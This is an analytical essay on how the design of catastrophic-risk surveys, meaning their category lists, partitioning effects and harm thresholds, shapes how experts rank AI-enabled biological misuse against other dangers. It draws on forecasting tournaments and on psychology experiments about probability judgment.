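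Some much older results come from a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, handed the participants an informal questionnaire about disasters that might happen before 2100. Their report, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), gives the median answers for three levels of harm. These are the main ones:

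| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

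This survey listed engineered pandemics as a separate item, and respondents gave probabilities. Whether engineered pandemics or superintelligent AI ranked higher depended on the severity of the outcome. The median probability for an engineered pandemic was three times that for AI at a million deaths and twice that for AI at a billion. For extinction, the median for AI was two and a half times that for an engineered pandemic.

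The reason seems to be that the participants pictured two different kinds of disaster. The median estimate for extinction by superintelligent AI was half the median for a million deaths by the same cause, while for an engineered pandemic it was one-fifteenth. A ratio of two medians isn't quite the typical participant's ratio, but the difference is too large for that to explain. The participants apparently thought that an AI system powerful and hostile enough to kill a million people would quite often be able to kill everyone, whereas a pandemic would probably leave survivors.

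The 2008 list, though, has no item specifically for AI-enabled biological misuse. The engineered pandemic could have been the work of a terrorist, a state or a careless laboratory, with or without help from AI. The AI item covered a superintelligent machine killing people, but not a person using an AI system as an assistant. A participant who foresaw somebody designing a virus with the help of a fairly ordinary AI program would presumably have counted it under engineered pandemics, and one who foresaw a superintelligence releasing a virus could have counted it under both items. We therefore can't derive a figure for AI-enabled biological misuse from these two items.

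The estimates are also not very reliable, because the participants had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes and gave quick guesses. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers but noted that some may have meant a probability of zero. If so, the medians are too high, especially for the risks that participants found far-fetched. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that specialists were already ranking engineered pandemics alongside AI, as a separate danger, eighteen years ago.

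### One item for all misuse, in 2021

By 2021, the field had split the danger from AI into several scenarios, but *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, had no separate item for biology. They contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, many at well-known organisations in the field, and 75 (56%) replied. This response rate was far higher than ESPAI's, but the population was much smaller and more like-minded.

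Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Respondents then said how likely each of five scenarios, or an "other" option, was to have been the cause. Three of the scenarios involved AI systems escaping human control, suddenly or gradually. The fourth was a war that AI had made possible or made worse, and the fifth was deliberate misuse of AI.

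The researchers disagreed widely about which scenario was most likely, with no clear favourite, and most were very unsure of their own answers. This at least means that specialists in AI safety did not dismiss misuse in favour of scenarios about machines with their own goals, as outsiders sometimes assume they do.

The misuse result means very little for biology because the category covered both a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and a dictator who used AI to make his rule permanent. If a government had released the same virus during a war, respondents might have chosen the war scenario instead. Even a biological attack that killed a hundred million people would have counted only if humanity failed to recover.

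The answers are also conditional on AI causing an existential catastrophe, so they are not probabilities that misuse will cause one. If someone gave misuse 15% and thought there was a 10% chance that AI would ever lead to an existential catastrophe, the implied probability of a catastrophe through misuse was 1.5%. If they had put the chance of catastrophe at 50% instead, it would have been 7.5%.

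### Picking one danger, or naming one unprompted

In a recent, smaller survey, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in the first days of October 2026 to choose the single main danger of the next ten years. *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, an article in the French trade publication Alliancy, reports that 37.9% chose malicious use, with cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons as the examples. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, economic upheaval and weaker institutions. Fewer chose alignment problems, where AI systems pursue goals that people never intended.

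That puts a category containing biological weapons in first place, but the percentages correspond to 39 and 29 people, and in a sample of this size a gap of ten could easily be due to chance. The category also includes disinformation, which is close to the two scenarios that led the ESPAI list on their own. If disinformation accounted for most of the 39 votes, biological weapons could have had almost no effect on the result. Alliancy also doesn't describe how Cybernews found its respondents, so it is hard to say whom the 103 represent.

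Researchers can also ask people to name a concern without giving them a list. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that included such a question, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The survey appears to be by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025). AI Impacts compares it unfavourably with its own survey because only 4% of those invited responded and the selection of invitees was less transparent.

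The 3% is compatible with the ESPAI results, as Portfolio points out, even though half of the researchers in 2024 gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar. Somebody can think that a disaster has a one in ten chance and still name misinformation when asked what worries them most. People mostly answer an open question with what is already on their minds, and each person gives only one item. Since few AI researchers work with pathogens, even those who would rate biological misuse highly on a list would probably seldom name it in response to such a question.

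### Why the surveys are not a test of the list

On the ESPAI list, the item that names engineered viruses ranks third to fifth. On the Delphi list, biological weapons share a category with cyberattacks, and that category ranks first as a top concern. Comparing these results might suggest that biology seems less important when listed separately, and that a broad category also gets votes from people worried about the other risks in it.

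That may be true, but these two surveys can't establish it, because they also differ in their respondents, time horizons and answer formats. The Delphi study also came nearly two years after ESPAI's 2023 round, and AI systems became much better at science in between. Any of these differences could have changed the order. The ESPAI item also isn't limited to biology, since it covers every powerful tool that a dangerous group might make.

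The older surveys make the comparison even harder. The 2008 participants answered before modern AI systems existed, and the 2021 respondents were told to assume a catastrophe and divide the probability among its possible causes. If biological misuse had ranked the same in all of these surveys, that would be fairly strong evidence that its rank doesn't depend much on which risks are listed. Its rank varied, and we can't tell which of several possible explanations is right.

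A clean test would randomly assign people from the same group to different lists at the same time. ESPAI already randomizes the wording of some other questions, and it could do so here by showing half of the respondents the present item and the other half an item that mentions only engineered viruses. If the 1,345 people who rated the scenarios in 2023 had been split this way, chance would rarely have produced a gap of more than about five points between the halves, so a larger gap would have been good evidence that the wording had changed the answer.

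## How grouping and splitting categories changes judged risk

Since the 1970s, psychologists have given different groups of people different lists of the same possibilities and compared their answers, a test the surveys above lack. The lists covered car trouble, university courses and the weather rather than AI, but the results are relevant to any survey that could list biological weapons separately or within a broader category. They mostly suggest that people give a danger more weight when it is listed separately. Separate listing doesn't necessarily make answers more accurate, though, and it may lower a risk's ranking when a survey asks people to pick their top concerns.

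### The fault-tree experiments

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when such a diagram leaves out causes, using the example of a car that fails to start.

*Facts vs. Fears*, a later chapter by the same researchers (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), describes the experiment. A group of 93 students saw a list of six kinds of cause (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief) and a seventh line for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 failures to start were due to each. Two smaller groups of students did the same with three of the six causes missing. They were told that the list probably didn't cover everything, which was why it had a line for other problems.

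Anyone who noticed that causes were missing should have added their share to "all other problems". The table compares the share that category received with the share it should have received, judging by the answers of people who saw the full list.

| Who saw the shortened list | Missing causes | Share due to "all other problems" | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
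| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students who saw the full list gave "all other problems" 7.8%. The first group in the table should have given it six times as much, but gave it less than twice as much. They assigned most of the share that belonged to the removed causes to the causes still listed. Although nothing about batteries had changed, the share of failures attributed to battery trouble rose from 26% to 43%.

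The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues conclude that they were almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. The mechanics may have done slightly better than that suggests. They gave "all other problems" about half the share it should have had, while students with the same shortened list gave it less than a third. But with 16 mechanics in one group and 13 in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

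In a second study, people who saw a shortened list also thought starting failures of all kinds were less common. A short list can therefore lower the estimated total as well as change each category's share. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch of the tree was more important when it was shown as two separate branches.

These results suggest that an "other" option does little to make up for leaving a risk out of a survey. They apply less directly to the Delphi study, where the definition of weapons and cyberattacks mentioned biological weapons. Support theory covers this milder case, in which a broad category includes a danger but doesn't list it separately.

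### Support theory

According to standard probability theory, two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people don't judge events at all, but descriptions of events. Each description *A* has some amount of support, *s*(*A*), which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of *A* and *B* is true, the judged probability that it is *A* is:

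P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

The theory's other main assumption concerns unpacking, which means replacing a broad description with the specific cases it contains. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use homicide as an example. Every homicide is the work of either an acquaintance or a stranger, so the two cases together cover the category. Support theory assumes that:

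*s*(homicide) ≤ *s*(homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ *s*(by an acquaintance) + *s*(by a stranger)

The first step holds because the longer description may remind people of cases they had overlooked or make cases they already knew about more salient. The second holds because people still form a single impression of the combined description instead of judging each case separately and adding up the results.

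Suppose someone is judging whether the next great AI disaster will involve "weapons or cyberattacks" or "something else". If the support is 3 for weapons or cyberattacks and 7 for something else, the judged probability of weapons or cyberattacks is 3/10, or 30%. Now replace the first description with "a cyberattack, a biological weapon or another weapon", without giving the person any new information about the world, and suppose that these three have support of 2, 1 and 1 on their own. The new description has support of between 3 and 4, so its judged probability is between 30% and 4/11, or about 36%. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If a longer description of "something else" raised its support from 7 to 9, again without new information, the probability of weapons or cyberattacks would fall to 3/12, or 25%.

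Koehler and his co-authors tested a consequence of this theory on 115 students and staff at Stanford. They told participants that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. Participants then judged the probability of each major separately. Exactly one of the four had to be right, so the answers should have added up to 100%, but for 108 of the 115 people they added up to more. Each judgment named one major and grouped the other three as "some other major", which favored the named one. Researchers have found the same excess in the judgments of physicians and options traders.

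The excess was larger when the course seemed to fit all four majors, so statistics produced higher totals than French literature. This could matter for AI surveys because news of a generally more capable AI system is evidence for many dangers at once. Raising the probability of all of them can be reasonable, because more than one could happen. But support theory suggests people would raise them all even if only one could happen, so a rise in all the ratings is hard to interpret.

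According to support theory, if the Delphi panel had rated each type of weapon separately, the ratings would probably have added up to more than the 21.0% it gave weapons and cyberattacks as a whole. A separate question about biological weapons would therefore probably have produced a higher figure than we would get by dividing the 21.0% among the types.

Tversky and Koehler found a smaller excess when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. Survey designers could therefore ask in how many of 100 possible futures an attack happens. This probably wouldn't solve the problem, since the fault-tree question also asked for a number out of 100.

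### Partition dependence

Lists also have an effect because people who have to divide 100% among several options seem to start from equal shares (the "ignorance prior"), then adjust too little towards what they believe. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call the resulting bias partition dependence. In five studies, answers leaned towards equal shares of whatever list the researchers had supplied. Fox and Clemen argue that earlier explanations of the fault-tree results, such as options coming to mind more easily when people see them, can't fully account for this pattern.

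A weighted average is the simplest way to write this down, and *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) uses a linear model of this kind. If the list has *n* options, and π is the share the evidence alone would suggest to this person, then:

judged share = λ/*n* + (1 − λ)π

Here λ is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. At λ = 0 the list has no effect, and at λ = 1 the person ignores the evidence.

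Suppose λ = 0.4 and a survey asks experts to divide 100% among the possible causes of an AI catastrophe. The evidence shares below are invented.

| Cause | Share the evidence suggests | Judged share, four lines | Judged share, three lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 50% | 40% | 43% |
| Biological weapon | 10% | 16% | Merged |
| Autonomous weapon | 10% | 16% | Merged |
| Both weapon types together | 20% | 32% | 25% |
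| Other | 30% | 28% | 31% |

With four lines, each has a starting share of 0.4/4, or 10%. Biological weapons and autonomous weapons each get 10% + (0.6 × 10%) = 16%, for a total of 32%. If the survey merges the two, they get a single starting share of 0.4/3, or 13.3%, and their total is 13.3% + (0.6 × 20%) = 25.3%. Merging them lowers their total by almost seven points, though the respondent's beliefs are the same.

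Both totals are above the 20% that the evidence suggests, but the merged one is closer. In this example, splitting the category therefore gives biological weapons more weight but makes the estimate less accurate. The effect also depends on how the designers divide the other risks. If they split cyberattacks into attacks on banks and attacks on power grids, the list would have five lines and the share for biological weapons would fall from 16% to 14%.

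Survey designers have a lot of freedom in choosing categories. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviews existing lists of catastrophic AI risks and finds the choice of categories fairly subjective. Chin's own list has six categories, including one for CBRN weapons and two for loss of control over AI systems (sudden and gradual). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has four, including one each for CBRN weapons and loss of control. If a survey asked respondents to divide the total risk among the categories, starting from an even split would give CBRN weapons a sixth on Chin's list and a quarter on the EU's. Loss of control would start at a third on Chin's list, because it fills two categories there, and at a quarter on the EU's.

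The size of λ in a real survey is uncertain, and 0.4 is only an illustration. The best recent evidence on whether the effect is real comes from *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025), which repeated four experiments from 2003 with 603 Americans. These experiments varied the wording of a question rather than a printed list. One version asked how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day of the coming week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no, and so a starting point of one half. Another asked how likely it was that the week's hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of one seventh. In one of the original experiments, people read part of a job applicant's recommendation letter and judged the applicant's chance of getting the job. The median answer was 40% with the first style of question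 and 23% with the second.

Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful. They found the effect again in most of the probability questions, including the one about the job applicant, but it was weaker than in the original. They found no consistent effect in one other probability question or in the experiment where people chose between two gambles. This is decent evidence that the effect exists, but the effect varies too much to correct a survey's results with a fixed λ.

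### Which survey questions each effect applies to

The formula for partition dependence requires options that exclude each other and shares that add up to 100%, so it doesn't fit risks that people rate independently. The Delphi experts, for example, could have given all 24 risks a high chance of catastrophe. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question about a single risk may lean towards 50%, as in the first question about Sunday, but adding another risk to the list wouldn't change that. Support theory still applies to these ratings, because it requires only a description and an alternative.

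Of the surveys above, the formula best fits the one Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran in 2021. Three of its six options involved AI systems escaping human control and one covered misuse, so respondents who gave every option an equal share would assign 50% to loss of control and about 17% to misuse, whatever the evidence. The researchers surveyed did not agree on which option was most likely, which could result from a strong pull towards equal shares or from real differences of opinion.

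The Delphi study has the same problem, though less obviously. Each expert divided 100 points among five mutually exclusive levels of harm, so the starting share for a catastrophe would be 20%. With λ = 0.4, an expert whose evidence suggested a 2% chance of catastrophe would write 9.2%. An expert who thought one risk had a 1% chance and another 5% would write 8.6% and 11%, so a fivefold difference would shrink to a ratio of about 1.3. The top five risks all had mean severities above 3.4, so the panel's averages were not simply equal shares, which would give every risk a mean of 3.00. But a partial pull towards 20% would still raise the reported probability of catastrophe for any risk where the experts thought that probability was very small.

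The number of levels also affects the answers. If Saeri and colleagues had split "more than 1 million deaths" into three levels (1 to 10 million, 10 to 100 million, and more than 100 million), the starting share for these outcomes would have risen from one fifth to three sevenths. An expert with λ = 0.4 whose evidence suggested a 5% chance of more than a million deaths would then have answered about 20% instead of 11%.

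Questions that ask for top concerns work differently because respondents can pick only a few items. When two items overlap, people with the same worry may split their picks between them, and both can then rank below an item that fewer people care about. Elections have the same problem, called vote splitting, when two similar candidates run against a third.

Suppose that 27 of 100 experts pick "weapons and cyberattacks", 16 because of hacking and 11 because of biological weapons. If the survey separates the two and everyone picks only the item they had in mind, hacking gets 16 picks and biological weapons get 11, so both fall below an item with 22. Biological weapons would seem to have lost support only because they were listed separately. Experts with picks left over could choose both new items, which would weaken or even reverse the effect.

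Vote splitting may have helped the weapons category come first in the Delphi study. Of the experts, 26.8% picked weapons, 22.1% picked disinformation, and 21.6% picked the loss of a shared set of facts. The last two are closely related. If everyone who picked either of them had instead picked a single combined item, that item would have come first unless at least 16.9% of the panel, or about three quarters of those who picked disinformation, had picked both. Vote splitting may also have hurt biological weapons, since an expert worried about them could pick either the weapons category or dangerous capabilities.

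### Does splitting a category make the answers more accurate?

The fault-tree researchers compared the answers of people who saw a short list with those of people who saw a long one. They didn't compare either set of answers with a count of real breakdowns, so the difference shows only that at least one set is wrong. The longer list may be more accurate because people forget what they can't see, but this comparison can't establish that.

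People may exaggerate rare dangers when they consider them one at a time. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which people estimated annual US deaths from 41 causes. They put botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, at 183 deaths when the true figure was about 2, and tornadoes at 564 when it was about 100. They underestimated common, undramatic causes, putting diabetes at about 1,500 deaths when it killed nearly 39,000 people. A biological attack is rare and dramatic, so giving it its own survey category might well produce an overestimate. On the other hand, there is no death toll from past AI-enabled pandemics to check estimates against, and experts who have never seen such an event may find it hard to imagine, in which case a separate category would correct an oversight.

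Slovic and his co-authors also warn that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, regardless of the evidence. They cite the 1970s, when scientists working on recombinant DNA raised the remote possibility that newly created organisms might escape, and quickly regretted it as public debate turned to ever scarier scenarios. Many AI researchers have already heard a lot about engineered viruses and would think of them without a prompt, so naming the risk on a list may add little to how likely they judge it to be.

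Listing what a category contains can also lower its estimated risk. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, though it can't be. People seemed to be averaging the two likelihoods. Someone who thought a catastrophic cyberattack had a 20% chance and a catastrophic biological attack 2% might then give "a cyberattack or a biological attack" about 11%, the average of the two. If experts average like this, adding a far-fetched example to a category's definition would lower its rating, and a broad category could hide a large risk by mixing it with small ones. Support theory predicts neither effect, so it is at best an incomplete account of how people judge a list.

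Expertise may weaken the effect of how a list's categories are divided, but it probably doesn't remove it. Fox and Clemen found that partition dependence shrank as people knew more about the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a mathematical model of how people form estimates, offers a plausible explanation. In the model, equal shares are a sensible starting point for someone with no reason to favour any option, and that starting point matters less as relevant knowledge accumulates. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced staff of large accounting firms judged possible events at an audit client, a task in their own field. When the researchers unpacked one hypothesis into four equivalent ones, its judged likelihood more than doubled, which suggests that expertise alone is not a reliable safeguard.

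On biological misuse, we should still expect lists to influence AI researchers more than the biosecurity specialists whom Williams and colleagues surveyed.

### An experiment on AI risks

The experiments above were all about other subjects. A test on AI risks could go beyond rewording a single ESPAI item and still be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask people to assume that AI contributes to an event that kills more than a million people before 2050, and to divide 100 points among the possible main causes. They would randomly assign each person to one of four lists, identical except for these lines:

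| List | Lines for weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | One line: "weapons and cyberattacks" |
| 2 | One line: "cyberattacks, biological weapons and other weapons" |
| 3 | Three lines: cyberattacks; biological weapons; other weapons |
| 4 | As list 3, but with separate lines for biological attacks that begin in January to June and in July to December |

A higher total on list 2 than on list 1 would show the effect of reminding people what the category contains. Any further increase on list 3 would come from the extra lines. List 4 splits the category by the calendar, which doesn't remind people of any new danger. If the total for biological weapons still rose, partition dependence would be the likely reason.

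In the worked example, the difference between separate and merged lines was almost seven points. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, about 140 people per list would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If λ were 0.2, the difference would be half as big and the study would need about 560 people per list. ESPAI could recruit enough AI researchers for the smaller version, but the 84 people who rated weapons and cyberattacks in the Delphi study would be too few. Other groups could pick their top three concerns from the same lists, to measure vote splitting, or give each risk a separate probability, to test support theory without a fixed total. Including some biosecurity specialists would show whether subject knowledge reduces these effects.

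To find out which list produces better answers, the researchers would also need to ask questions whose answers will soon be known. They could ask what share of next year's reported AI incidents will involve fraud, hacking or faulty medical advice, showing some people three separate categories and others a single merged one. They could then compare both sets of forecasts with the incidents reported that year.

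## How the definition of a catastrophe changes the order

Two surveys that list the same risks can rank them differently if they define a catastrophe differently. A definition has two parts, the amount of harm and its cause. If 50 deaths are enough, ordinary accidents and software failures count, and they happen far more often than biological attacks. If the event has to kill hundreds of millions of people, little counts besides wars, pandemics and AI systems turning against humanity. The cause is hardest to settle for a pandemic that somebody starts with an AI system's help, which could count as an AI catastrophe, a biological one, both or neither.

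### Fifty deaths or 800 million

LEAP gives the best recent evidence on how the size of a disaster affects forecasts, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel about a small AI disaster and a very large one in the same three weeks of May and June 2026. The small disaster was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035.

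Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure as the likely cause of such a catastrophe. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by a lower tier of transport accidents and deliberate human weaponization of AI. Biological misuse presumably falls under weaponization, which would rank it roughly level with transport accidents or below them. The weaponization category excludes cyberattacks, which are usually deliberate too but are listed separately.

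The large disaster was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people today) within five years. The table shows the experts' median probabilities, and its middle row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
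| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. (*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* disputes how the panel was asked about the likelihood of rapid progress, which is a separate matter from what would follow if it happened.)

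The institute's summary of the panel's written reasons deals mainly with the speed of AI progress and gives no specific causes for the larger catastrophe. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

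We can't infer the causes of the larger catastrophe from those of the smaller event. Any AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people also passes the 50-death threshold, but the experts' median estimates for 2050 are 2% for the larger catastrophe and 62% for the major harm event, so only about one in thirty futures with a major harm event would include the larger catastrophe. Deliberate weaponization could account for the full 2% while making up only a few of the 62 percentage points.

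*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* summarises forecasts from the site Metaculus about the causes of larger catastrophes, using the same threshold of 10% of humanity. Forecasters gave AI nearly half of the total probability, and gave nuclear war and biological catastrophes most of the rest. Crashes and infrastructure errors don't appear as leading causes. This is decent evidence that biology moves up the order as the threshold rises, though Metaculus also lists AI and biology separately, so an AI-assisted pandemic could be counted under either.

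### Why a rare disaster can come first

The order can change even if a forecaster's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a forecaster expects at most one disaster of each of the two kinds below by 2050, and assigns these invented probabilities to three possible death tolls.

| Deaths | Failure of AI-run infrastructure | AI-enabled biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 3% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1.5% |
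| 1 billion | 0% | 0.5% |

If a catastrophe is defined as at least 50 deaths, every row of the table counts, and infrastructure ranks first with 60.1%, compared with 5% for the biological attack. If the threshold is 100,000 deaths, the first row no longer counts, and the biological attack ranks first with 2%, compared with 0.1% for infrastructure. If the threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, only the biological attack still counts, with 0.5%.

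The gap in expected harm is much larger. For infrastructure it is (0.60 × 200) + (0.001 × 1,000,000), or 1,120 deaths. For the biological attack it is about 5 million. If *X* is the number of deaths, there is a simple relation between expected harm and the answers to threshold questions:

expected deaths = P(*X* ≥ 1) + P(*X* ≥ 2) + P(*X* ≥ 3) + …

An event that kills 200 people contributes to the first 200 terms of this sum, and one that kills a billion contributes to the first billion. Respondents to a survey with a single threshold estimate only one term. If that term is P(*X* ≥ 50), their answers give almost no information about the rest of the sum, which would contain nearly all the expected deaths from a pandemic.

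Expected harm isn't necessarily the better guide in practice, because it can depend mostly on the number for which the forecaster has the least evidence. In the example, 99.7% of the expected toll of a biological attack comes from the 0.5% chance of a billion deaths. If the true chance were 0.005%, the expected toll would fall from 5 million to about 65,000, which is still far above the toll for infrastructure. The order is therefore fairly reliable here, even though the amount is close to a guess.

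### When money counts as much as deaths

Under the Delphi study's definition and some others, financial damage alone can make an event a catastrophe, and the amount of damage treated as equivalent to one death varies enormously from one definition to another.

One low threshold, for a "major AI-enabled terror event," comes from a Harvard paper. Co-author Stephen Casper defines the term in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), as a terrorism incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He says the team took these thresholds from certain laws on frontier AI. A higher threshold comes from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. The last column of the table divides the damage threshold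 by the number of deaths.

| Definition | Deaths | Damage | Damage that counts as much as one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled terror event (Harvard) | More than 50, or as many serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| Major harm event (LEAP) | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| One of AIRO's levels | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Catastrophic level (Delphi study) | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

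The Delphi study treated a cyberattack that costs just over $100 billion and kills nobody like a million deaths, while LEAP treated it like a large bus crash. An event could therefore qualify in LEAP much more easily through deaths than through financial losses, but LEAP's forecasters still ranked cyberattacks near the top. Perhaps they expected attacks on hospitals or power grids to kill people, or thought losses of $100 billion were quite likely.

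The Harvard and LEAP definitions start at almost the same number of deaths, yet they lead to different lists of dangers. Casper says that AI companies and government institutes mainly worry about biological, chemical and cyber risks, while LEAP's forecasters named infrastructure errors and military systems ahead of weaponization. Casper was describing what companies and institutes test for, which isn't a forecast, but a simpler explanation for the difference is that his team counts only terrorism. That excludes every accident, leaving far fewer other risks to rank alongside biological weapons at 50 deaths.

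As in the Delphi study, it also matters whether smaller losses are added together. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. If AI progress is rapid, the median LEAP expert expects $70 billion in 2031, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Cybercrime losses could therefore come close to $100 billion in a single year without any one attack being a catastrophe. Those losses could count together under AIRO, which adds up the harm from separate incidents, but not under LEAP's major harm question, which is about a single event.

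Pandemics raise a similar problem because they last for years. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people in a year. One of their starting points was an annual chance of 4%, which over ten years gives 1 − (1 − 0.04)¹⁰, or 33.5%. They also found that, after adjusting for population, pandemic deaths had passed the threshold in 12 of the last 100 years, but only four of those years came right after a year below it. Treating all 12 years as separate events would give an annual chance of 12% and a ten-year chance of 72%. By either count, pandemics would rank high on almost any list with a threshold of a million deaths, and AI had no part in causing the past ones.

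None of these definitions subtracts the lives AI might save from the deaths it might cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports LEAP's tenth wave, which covered benefits and did not repeat the catastrophe questions. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. The difference is 1.15 million fewer deaths in one year, which is more than the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe.

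### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts are mainly of historical interest. It remains useful because the same people estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens at more than one level of harm. The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000. These are the superforecasters' median probabilities by 2100.

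| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |

The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first for catastrophe and AI first for extinction. They apparently expected a nuclear war to leave many survivors. For nuclear weapons, their median forecast for extinction was about a fiftieth of their median for catastrophe, while for AI it was more than a sixth.

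Biology ranked last of the three human-made risks in both columns. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the experts as a group also thought it the least likely of the three to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Many forecasters doubted that anyone would have much use for a biological weapon, because they thought it can't be aimed, is difficult and expensive to develop, and has never worked well in the past. Others replied that a country without nuclear weapons might want one as a deterrent, that a group hoping to kill everyone wouldn't need to aim it, and that better technology might remove some of the drawbacks. The sceptics' argument is fairly strong for governments and for terrorists with political goals, but much weaker for the rare attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible, and who matters most at the highest thresholds.

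The organisers also left the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because they considered them an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Participants debating in writing how a pathogen might kill a tenth of humanity might have given somebody ideas. Participants instead answered these questions only in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons, so the low ranking of biology rests on forecasts that nobody had to defend.

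The biorisk experts in the tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters. The first row of the next table comes from the main tournament, where participants could discuss their forecasts, and the other two rows come from the survey afterwards.

| Level of harm | Engineered pathogen: biorisk experts | Engineered pathogen: superforecasters | Natural pathogen: biorisk experts | Natural pathogen: superforecasters |
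|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dies | 10.25% | 4% | 8.14% | 3.63% |
| At least 10% dies | 3% | 0.8% | 0.85% | 1% |
| Extinction | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

The superforecasters' order changes twice in this table. They thought engineered pathogens slightly more likely than natural ones to kill 1% of humanity, slightly less likely to kill 10%, and more than five times as likely to cause extinction. The first two differences are small enough to ignore, but the third is harder to dismiss. Some people have survived every natural disease so far, so anyone who expects a pathogen to cause extinction will probably expect it to be an engineered one.

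The gap between the two groups also widened as the level of harm rose. For engineered pathogens, the experts' median estimate was about 2.6 times the superforecasters' for the death of 1% of humanity, nearly four times for 10%, and a hundred times for extinction. Both groups took the risk of a large engineered pandemic seriously and disagreed mainly about whether it would cause extinction.

This has a large effect on expected harm. Expected deaths are at least the threshold death toll multiplied by the probability of passing it. With a world population of 8 billion, the superforecasters' 0.8% chance of catastrophe implies at least 6.4 million expected deaths from engineered pathogens, but their 0.01% chance of extinction implies only 0.8 million. The experts' figures imply at least 24 million from catastrophe and 80 million from extinction. A superforecaster could therefore mostly ignore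 extinction when ranking engineered pathogens by expected harm, while for a biorisk expert it would make up most of the total.

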